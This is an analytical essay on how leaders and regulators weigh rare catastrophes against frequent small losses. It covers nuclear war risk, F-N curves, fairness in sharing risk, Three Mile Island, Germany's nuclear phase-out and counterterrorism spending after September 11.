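Suppose planners estimate the yearly probability of the larger hazard at 1 in 10,000. The leader thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that they are right and a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. His overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. With 10 million lives at stake, the expected loss rises from 1,000 deaths a year to nearly 6,000.

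The same doubt matters much less for the smaller hazard. If planners put its probability at 1 in 1,000 and the leader again allows a 5 per cent chance that the truth is 1 in 100, the expected loss rises only from 1,000 deaths a year to 1,450. He would prefer the smaller hazard only because he has less faith in very small probabilities than the planners do, though to them he would seem to have a special horror of catastrophe.

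Leaders had good reason to doubt American nuclear planners' estimates. The planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades, and in Kaysen's study of a limited strike, the possible outcomes ranged from no Soviet weapons surviving to almost all of them surviving. McDermott reviews evidence that people are overconfident in many fields, including national security. Weather forecasters predict rain well because they make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. They are worse at predicting rarer events such as hurricanes and tornadoes, and nuclear crises offer even fewer chances to learn.

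There is less evidence that leaders rejected plans because they distrusted the models. Feiveson thought that presidents and politburos might privately disbelieve the strategists' calculations, but he was guessing. Kennedy worried that an air strike on Cuba would miss some missiles, but General Taylor had told him it would, so he was accepting military advice.

If a leader's only objection is that he doubts the planners' estimates, better evidence should reassure him. He and the planners should nearly agree about a hazard with a long record, such as river flooding, and disagree most about one that has never happened. He should also question alarming estimates, not just comforting ones. If he doubts only the estimates that make a risky plan look safe, he probably has another reason for disliking the plan.

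### Why the same leaders neglect prevention

Many leaders do not spend heavily on preventing catastrophes, even if they dread them. Rendall compares nuclear war to a pandemic, which experts can foresee in general terms but governments keep putting off dealing with. He thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. At that rate, each leader will probably leave office before a war happens.

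Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on climate change. Countries with nuclear weapons benefit now, through higher status and what many people believe is a lower risk of conventional war. The harm comes only if deterrence fails, which may happen long after the people who benefited have died. Even at a steady risk of 1 per cent a year, a country is more likely than not to get through 50 years without a war.

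A large war could also damage the environment for everyone born afterwards, so Rendall argues that much of the expected harm from nuclear weapons falls on future generations. Each generation may think the weapons are worth keeping, until one of them fights the war. He also thinks nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. This assumes that the risk never falls close to zero, and he accepts that new technology or a more stable peace might remove the danger first. But even if war is not inevitable, a leader can be tempted to delay acting as long as war is unlikely during his own term.

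Many people expect to suffer from a nuclear war themselves, so selfishness towards future generations is only part of the problem. In two surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetime at close to 50 per cent. At the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s, 44 per cent of students thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least 50 per cent, but only 12 per cent were involved in any issue directly related to the arms race. Researchers asked other Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, and the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were immediate problems.

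Rendall adds that people put off problems with no easy solution, especially when they think other countries are to blame. An official who reduces the risk of war will also struggle to prove it and may get no credit, much like the presidents in Healy and Malhotra's study who spent money on preparedness. Probability neglect makes this worse because, as Sunstein points out, people who ignore probabilities can treat a real risk as if it did not exist, so a leader horrified by a briefing may later forget the danger.

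Bundy wrote about a decision that would bring a bomb down on a city. To the leader making it, that decision also looks different from one that slightly raises the chance of a bomb, such as putting off arms talks or keeping missiles on alert for another year. Ten decisions that each carry a 1 per cent risk of war carry a combined risk of about 9.6 per cent. A leader who would refuse a single gamble at those odds may make all ten decisions without feeling that he has gambled with a city.

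Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship uses the difference between choosing a disaster and risking one. He imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would die, but either can dance about on the loose gravel until the other gives in. The dancing works as a threat because both might fall by accident.

The political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that chance never fully replaces choice. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems gave false alarms. None of these events could start a nuclear war unless somebody decided to respond with nuclear weapons. A leader who takes a risk therefore relies on his own later judgement and on his enemy's, when both leaders may be frightened,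 angry or humiliated. Even if he sincerely intends never to start a nuclear war, he may put himself in a position where he is more likely to start one.

Pauly and McDermott rely mainly on theory and psychological research, so they explain how leaders could misjudge a risk but not how often they do. In a roundtable on their work, the political scientist Joshua Rovner suggested that brinkmanship threats might neither win concessions nor cause wars to escalate. If he is right, some risks leaders ran were smaller than they looked. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect was still unclear.

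Taking a risk also leaves a leader more room to deny responsibility afterwards. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of July 1914. Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had given up on peace and decided to let events take their course, whereas many people believe that Europe's leaders lost control of events that month. Other scholars dispute Trachtenberg's reading. He also thought that leaders are more careful when they expect history to hold them responsible, and that talk of events spiralling out of control gives politicians an excuse.

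## Is it reasonable to give one large loss extra weight?

A leader may dread a catastrophe for reasons, such as fear of blame, that would not justify giving it extra weight. Economists who ask whether anything would justify it usually start with a function u(N), which measures how bad it is when N people die in one event. If every death counts the same, u(N) is proportional to N, and a planner who minimises expected badness also minimises expected deaths. Under catastrophe aversion, badness rises faster than N, so one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

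A common formula for how bad it is to lose N lives in one event is u(N) = Nᵞ. The exponent γ is 1 for a neutral person and more than 1 for someone averse to catastrophes. In the earlier example, a steady hazard kills 1,000 people every year and a rare one might kill 10 million. A leader who accepts the rare hazard in place of the steady one only once its yearly probability falls to 1 in 100,000 has a γ of 1.25, since 1/100,000 × 10,000,000¹·²⁵ = 1,000¹·²⁵. To this leader, 10 million deaths in one disaster are about 56 times as bad as 10 million separate deaths.

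In their research review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) give a more general definition, by which one risk is more catastrophic than another if its possible death tolls have the same average but are more spread out. Suppose the US president and vice president must fly to the same ceremony, and each flight has a probability *p* of crashing. If they share a plane, the chance that both die is *p*. If they fly separately, it is only *p*², but the chance that exactly one of them dies rises from zero to 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected number of deaths is 2*p* either way. They fly separately because the country needs at least one of them to survive.

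A strict one-city limit of the kind Bundy described does not fit this formula. A leader with such a limit would refuse any probability of losing a city, but under the formula a small enough probability of that loss is acceptable, however large γ is.

### Limits for dangerous factories

Regulators of chemical plants must decide how much rarer a larger accident has to be. Many use an F-N curve, which shows the expected frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes go up in powers of ten, and the regulator draws a straight line as the limit. A slope of −1 is neutral between small and large accidents, because an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Each tenfold range of accident sizes can then add the same number of expected deaths.

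The Dutch chose a slope of −2, which meant that accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the Dutch target was 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for those with 100 or more.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a single figure, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE considers an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The other British figures below come from a line that HSE staff later drew through that point, assuming a neutral slope. The Dutch figure for 50 deaths is also calculated from the Dutch line.

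| Deaths in one accident | Dutch target, per year | British limit on a neutral line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The table exaggerates the difference between the two countries. Dutch authorities had to consider their country's figures but were not legally bound to meet them. The British figure is the upper limit of tolerable risk, and operators below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

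HSE based its figure on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. Planners then turned this political decision about one place into a general British limit.

HSE warns that the rule applies directly only to major industrial sites, but extending the lines to larger losses shows how strict even the neutral one is. For an event that kills 500,000 people, the neutral line gives a limit of 1 in 50 million a year, and the Dutch line gives 1 in 250 trillion. By comparison, Bundy put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis alone at 1 in 100.

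The steeper slope of −2 implies that an accident's badness rises with the square of the deaths, so one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as a hundred accidents that kill ten each. A regulator who applied this literally would let up to 1,000 people die in the smaller accidents to prevent 100 deaths in a large one.

F-N lines also have a flaw unrelated to slope. Evans and Verlander showed in 1997 that a regulator who applies an F-N line judges each plant only by its worst point on the graph. Suppose plant A can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, at frequencies that just meet all three Dutch targets. Plant B can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people once in 5 million years. Plant B fails because that frequency is double the target for 100 deaths. Yet plant A has more than five times as many expected deaths, and it is still about one and a half times as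 bad if badness rises with the square of the number of deaths in an accident.

British inspectors later went back to using expected deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told them to prefer that measure because researchers had questioned giving explicit extra weight to scale. But the rules on cost still gave large losses some extra weight. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. One suggested ceiling on cost was ten times the benefit, so an operator close to the limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death prevented.

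The Netherlands has loosened its rule too. Its Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, no longer prescribes the F-N curve, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet from a Dutch fire-service centre of expertise. Authorities must still take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Many municipalities still use the old measure. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, den Breejen (2025) considers it unsuitable for small building projects. Beside a railway, the calculation covers about 52 hectares, while a small project takes up one or two. An existing building 500 metres along the track can therefore determine whether a new house needs extra protection.

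Officials have sometimes cited public opinion to justify giving large accidents special treatment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total. Rheinberger and Treich found little support for this claim. Of the 19 survey results they list, 13 suggest that people prefer the more catastrophic risk, three are mixed, and only three, including the study of officials in Lyon, show catastrophe aversion.

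In one of the surveys, researchers asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Only 20 per cent thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When Carlsson and colleagues asked Swedes about traffic safety, the public also preferred to prevent the frequent accidents that kill one person each. About 40 per cent of public administrators took each side, and the rest were indifferent.

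Most of these surveys concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people may answer as they do because they cannot feel how much worse a larger number is. In one study, participants said officials should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but excused rare large ones as random. These findings don't settle what a government should do about a risk to millions, but they weaken the argument that a regulator should use a steep line because the public wants it.

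### Sharing a risk fairly

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Imagine 100 people who face a danger that officials can handle in two ways. They can let one known person die and save the rest, or they can expose everyone to an independent 1 per cent chance of death. Expected deaths are one in both cases, but the possible outcomes differ:

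| Deaths | One known person dies | Everyone runs a 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36.6% |
| One | 100% | 37.0% |
| Two or more | 0% | 26.4% |

Most people would call the shared risk fairer than letting one known person die. But the shared risk brings a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths, which the other option rules out. If badness rises with the square of the number of deaths, the shared risk has an expected badness of 1.99, against 1 for the known death, so a planner who used that formula would let the known person die.

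The conflict appears with as few as two people. Suppose their chances of death, *p* and *q*, are independent and add up to 20 per cent. If one person carries all the risk, they cannot both die. If each carries 10 per cent, the chance that both die is 1 per cent. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 80 to 81 per cent, and the chance of exactly one death falls from 20 to 18 per cent. In general, sharing the risk changes the expected badness by *pq* × [u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)], where u(n) is the badness of n deaths. The bracketed term is positive whenever two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, so a catastrophe-averse planner will always prefer to leave the risk with one person. Anyone who judges only by the number of deaths and wants to share the risk has to treat two deaths as less than twice as bad as one.

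Keeney's proof assumes that each person's risk is independent. If the 100 people drew lots and exactly one died, everyone would have had the same 1 per cent chance. That would be fair beforehand and avoid a catastrophe. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports an experiment on a similar choice, in which nobody yet knew who the one victim would be. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the single certain death to independent risks for everyone. But when other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. In any case, officials can rarely arrange such a lottery for a chemical plant or a war.

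Drawing lots still leaves one person dead and 99 alive, and some people think that unfair too. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) separates the fairness of a process from the fairness of the deaths that result. Thomas Schelling gave an example in which the second kind matters. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all of them die, but almost no chance that some survive to mourn the others. Schelling thought society should let them fly together.

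It is sensible for a family to prefer that its members all live or all die together, but this would be a terrible principle for a nation. A government that cared only about equal outcomes would prefer a coin toss between everyone living and everyone dying to the certain death of half the population.

Regulators often combine two rules. The Dutch used the F-N line and also limited the risk at homes to 1 in a million a year, though for scattered houses this was only a target. The limit makes it harder for officials to reduce the worst possible death toll by concentrating the danger on a few people.

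### What a large disaster does besides kill

The better arguments for extra weight concern the effects on people other than the victims. Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of Americans. The expected loss is the same, but he argues that the larger loss would be far more than a million times as bad and deserves extra weight.

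He is surely right about how bad the collapse would be. The survivors could lose their government, hospitals and food supply, and many would die as a result. But a planner can include that harm in the loss and multiply by the probability as usual. If the collapse did as much harm as another 100 million deaths, the expected loss would be 300 instead of 200. The planner's mistake was to count only the first deaths, and correcting it does not require a γ above 1.

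This argument also can't justify a steep line for ordinary factories, because an accident that kills 100 people does not bring down a state. It applies to nuclear war, where planners often had no figure for social collapse and in effect counted it as zero. Some extra weight might have been better than zero, but it would have been a guess at the missing figure. Rheinberger and Treich also cite the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who argues that a big enough disaster would destroy the courts and insurers that normally give companies a reason to avoid accidents, so companies that don't expect to be sued afterwards have less reason to prevent one.

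Another argument is that the largest disasters are irreversible. Every death is permanent, but after a small disaster a government can learn from its mistakes. Over a century, the steady hazard and the rare one would each be expected to kill about 100,000 people if nothing changed. If the government learns enough in the first ten years to halve the steady hazard, the expected toll from that hazard falls to about 55,000. The government gets no such practice with the rare hazard, so the expected toll there stays at about 100,000. The steady hazard is then clearly better, even for a planner who gives every death the same weight.

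Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to recover. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion lives. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. Others think his total is much too small. If they count everyone who might have lived later, they are adding people to the loss rather than giving each death more weight because many happen at once.

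The economist Martin Weitzman made a more technical argument about climate change in 2009. For many risks, the probability falls so quickly as the loss grows that the worst cases hardly affect the average, but for a fat-tailed risk the probability falls slowly. The neutral F-N line is an example of a fat-tailed risk. On that line, accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people add as much to expected deaths as those that kill between 10 and 100, and total expected deaths keep growing as the line extends to larger accidents.

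Weitzman argued that people have too little evidence about the climate to rule out a fat tail of terrible outcomes. He combined this with a standard formula in which harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected harm is then also unlimited, so society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce it, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer gives a usable answer.

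Much of the debate that followed was about that formula. Real losses have a ceiling, because a disaster cannot kill more people than there are. Adding a ceiling makes the answer finite, but the answer may depend heavily on where planners put it and on probabilities that nobody can measure. Weitzman was right that this is a serious problem. Extra weight for large death tolls would make it worse. If badness rose with the square of the deaths, each tenfold range on the neutral line would matter ten times as much as the one below it, and the answer would depend almost entirely on the least certain estimates. A planner also can't put avoiding the worst case above everything else, because the remedy may have a worst case too. Rheinberger and Treich point out that engineering the climate carries catastrophic risks of its own.

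Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that an accident matters partly as a signal of further danger. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of railways, while a minor accident at a new kind of reactor may suggest that engineers have misunderstood the whole design.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose planners expect the reactor to have an accident once in 10,000 years but, like the leader who doubted such figures, allow a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is once in 100 years. If an accident happens in the first year, even one that kills nobody, the probability of the higher rate rises from 5 to 84 per cent, and their overall estimate of the risk rises 14-fold, from about 6 in 10,000 a year to about 84 in 10,000.

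This is a good reason to take some accidents more seriously than their death tolls alone would justify, but it applies only when an accident is surprising, and large accidents are not always surprising. It therefore counts against any formula based only on the number of deaths, including one that gives extra weight to large numbers.

Once a planner has counted all these harms, it is hard to defend giving deaths extra weight simply because they happen together. If the badness of an event rises with the square of the number of deaths, saving one of the 1,000 victims of an explosion is worth 1,999 times as much as saving someone who would have died alone. Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars object to such formulas because they make the value of helping one person depend on what happens to people whom the help does not affect.

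### How much prevention does cost-benefit analysis require?

A government can give up the extra weight without accepting more danger. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the same method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution, and conclude that the United States spends far too little on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

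One calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent over ten years. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

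Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 of every 9 people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
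- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The calculation gives catastrophe no extra weight and counts no foreign lives. It also depends little on future generations, since about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive in 2025. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

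The weakest step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar, and ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is a thought experiment, not evidence. On their cautious figures, the package would still pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in one world out of about 1,600, but not in one out of 10,000. The result also depends on Ord's risk estimates. If the true risk over ten years were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

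Parts of the case require taking much less on trust. Most of the money would go to measures against pandemics, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If the chance of another pandemic that bad is 1 per cent a year, cutting it to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the lowest values they use, that spending would be worthwhile if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

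They also think voters would accept such a policy, because its values are based on what people already pay to protect themselves. But a leader who finds a catastrophe unthinkable can still decline to pay for preventing it, even when a planner who weighs every death equally asks for the money. In 1965, McNamara passed over full fallout shelters, though they would have saved lives cheaply even if the chance of war over the decade was only 1 in 100.

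## How have governments responded to rare disasters in other technologies?

After a rare disaster, leaders often spend freely to prevent another or give up the technology altogether, but not always. The United States permanently changed how it regulates nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody, but it did little to prepare for the next pandemic after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans.

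### Three Mile Island

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and one of its own studies, WASH-740, made promotion harder. The study described what a severe reactor accident might do, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years. A later chairman of the commission called it an "albatross around our necks", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission began an update in 1964, but the estimated damage was even worse because reactors had become larger. Commission officials then set out to show how unlikely such an accident was.

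They chose Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to direct a three-year study. His team took a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traced the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The team calculated the probability of each path to a meltdown, then used weather and population data to estimate the deaths. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. The team estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year, and expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. In the worst accident they modelled, with a probability of about one in a billion, 3,300 people would die within about a year.

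These estimates look very different beside the British and Dutch limits for dangerous factories:

| Deaths in one accident | WASH-1400 estimate, per reactor per year | British limit on a neutral line | Dutch target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

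A reactor like this would pass the British limit easily but miss the Dutch target for 1,000 deaths by a factor of ten. Whether it was safe enough depended on how much extra weight a government gave to large accidents. Rasmussen's team left that judgement to "a broader segment of society".

The study's executive summary went further, putting the chance that any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million years, the same as for a meteorite. The comparison counted only early deaths. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor each year, the team also expected about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes the reaction in an essay also called *The Reactor Safety Study*. Outside reviewers praised the method but found some of the calculations "indefensible" and the summary far too reassuring about the uncertainty.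 The NRC accepted the criticism and withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

Two months later a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and official studies found no deaths attributable to the radiation.

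By then, American reactors had run for a total of about 400 years. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 per cent, so either the country was unlucky or the estimate was too low. The team had better predicted what a meltdown would involve. They had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes, and expected the typical meltdown to do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. But that figure excluded damage to the plant itself, where the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

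The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. The power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactor orders as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive, although people often blame the accident for ending the construction of American reactors. The accident also revived support for Rasmussen's method. By 1982, Wellock writes, the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, inspections and new designs.

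### Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami itself killed nearly 20,000 people. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation and about 2,000 to the strain of the evacuation.

Nobody in Germany died in the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and it revealed no new fault in German reactors. A government-funded study in 1989 had put the chance of severe core damage at one typical reactor at about 1 in 30,000 a year, before allowing for emergency measures by its staff. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. Within days of the accident she suspended the extension and took eight older reactors off the grid. About 250,000 people joined protests, and that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for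 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. By the summer Germany had decided to close every reactor by 2022. The last one shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the war in Ukraine.

Merkel had appointed an ethics commission to advise her. Some of its members rejected nuclear power outright because they thought multiplying damage by probability made no sense for a disaster with no clear limits. Others were willing to weigh the risks. Both groups supported closing the nuclear plants because they believed Germany had safer ways to make electricity.

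Germany burned more coal than it would have if it had kept its reactors open. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a computer model on hourly data from German power plants and used it to predict how each plant would have run without the closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of that, and gas, imports and brown coal supplied the rest. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, or roughly 7,500 by the end of 2017.

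Jarvis and colleagues put the net cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which the deaths made up $8.7 billion. They then tried assumptions more favourable to the phase-out:

| Assumption | Net cost per year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $12.2 billion |
| Reactor accidents and nuclear waste cost ten times as much | about $10.4 billion |
| Germany would have built less renewable power without the phase-out | $10.4 billion |
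| Preventing a death is worth $3 million instead of $7.9 million | $6.4 billion |

This estimate of the death toll is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the power plants instead of the plants' reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still attributed most of it to deaths from air pollution.

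Supporters of the phase-out object to this comparison. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, argues that critics wrongly assume Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants if it had kept its reactors. From 2010 to 2018, German wind and solar output grew by 92 terawatt-hours while nuclear output fell by 65. In France, which kept most of its reactors, wind and solar output grew by only 27 terawatt-hours. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, concede that coal would have declined sooner if Germany had kept its reactors and expanded renewables just as fast, but they doubt that renewables would have grown at that pace.

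Comparing two countries with different energy policies can't show how much the phase-out itself contributed. The change in the government's renewables target is better evidence. In 2010, when the government still planned to run reactors into the 2030s, it wanted renewables to supply 30 per cent of electricity by 2020. After Fukushima it raised the target to 35 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues used that difference to estimate how much renewable power the phase-out might have added, and regarded the result as an upper limit. But renewables had reached about 45 per cent by 2020, so the true effect could have been larger, though it would have had to be much larger to offset the deaths from coal.

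Other objections carry less weight. innovation4E's *One year after the nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2024) reports that the country generated less electricity from fossil fuels in 2023 than in any year since 1965. The economists' claim could still be true, because coal use could have fallen further with the reactors running. The energy researcher Mark Delucchi told Grist, for *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. He may be right, but people near the coal plants died in the meantime. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) gives a much higher toll of 24,000 premature deaths, assuming that coal replaced almost all the lost nuclear power.

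To justify Germany's reactor closures by the risk of an accident, a leader would have to count the accident as far worse than its estimated cost. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the closures would break even only if the reactors had a one-in-three chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima over 21 years. One estimate they cite gives an even chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk is at most a 1 per cent chance over the 21 years. A government would have to count the accident as at least 34 times as bad as its estimated cost of $750 billion. If the closures cost as little as the bottom of the published range, the figure would be nearer ten.

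Few Germans seem to have made that trade knowingly. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent supported the phase-out, but Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that many people lacked information about its costs. The cause of a meltdown is obvious, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a specific power plant. The four companies that owned the reactors opposed the closures, but probably less fiercely because they also owned coal plants that became more profitable.

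Some experts want to reverse the decision. In June 2026, former plant managers wrote to the government that restarting reactors was feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*). In November, Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported another call by experts for a change of energy policy.

### Spending after September 11

President Bush's intelligence briefing for 6 August 2001 warned that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States, but it gave no probability. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and cost about $200 billion, including the economic disruption. The government created the Department of Homeland Security and gave airport screening to a federal agency. Yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose from about $25 billion to $100 billion. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing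 the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimated the extra cost over the decade at more than $1 trillion, excluding the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. That total includes $100 billion for the time that passengers spent waiting at airports.

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), Mueller and Stewart asked how many attacks would have to occur each year, without any protection, before the extra $75 billion was worth spending. The answer is the spending divided by the loss from one attack and by the share of that loss the spending prevents. They assumed that the new measures prevented half:

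| Type of attack | Loss from one attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every four years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

In the twelve years after September 2001, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States. Mueller and Stewart accept that security measures stopped some plots, but most were small and several plotters were inept. They also doubt that officials were hiding bigger successes, since a Washington Post reporter who asked for examples received none. Some security spending may still have been worthwhile. The FBI's $3 billion a year for counterterrorism would pay for itself if it prevented 90 per cent of the loss from one attack like September 11 every 60 years.

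Giving extra weight to deaths from terrorism hardly changes the result. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure. Deaths accounted for only about $20 billion of the loss on September 11, so doubling their value reduces the number of such attacks the spending would have to prevent from 0.75 to 0.68 a year. The spending looks better if another attack would provoke another war as expensive as Iraq, but Mueller and Stewart reply that the sensible remedy is to avoid the overreaction.

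Officials praised this kind of analysis but avoided doing it. Congress's auditors asked the department to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that the study would "better inform Congress" but said it would burden its resources too much. Mueller and Stewart estimated that the study would take a few analysts up to a year. The auditors also called for a cost-benefit analysis of full-body scanners costing $1.2 billion a year, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone did one.

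One obstacle was that nobody had a good estimate of the probability of an attack. The department's documents described it with words like "high" and "imminent". To rank possible targets, officials often gave each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target that nobody was going to attack could therefore score 80 and outrank one that scored 50 for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood.

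Some leaders rejected probabilities on principle. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. If a bomb could cost $5 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $50 billion, which is ample reason to act. Treating that chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred and leaves no way to rank such threats by how likely they are.

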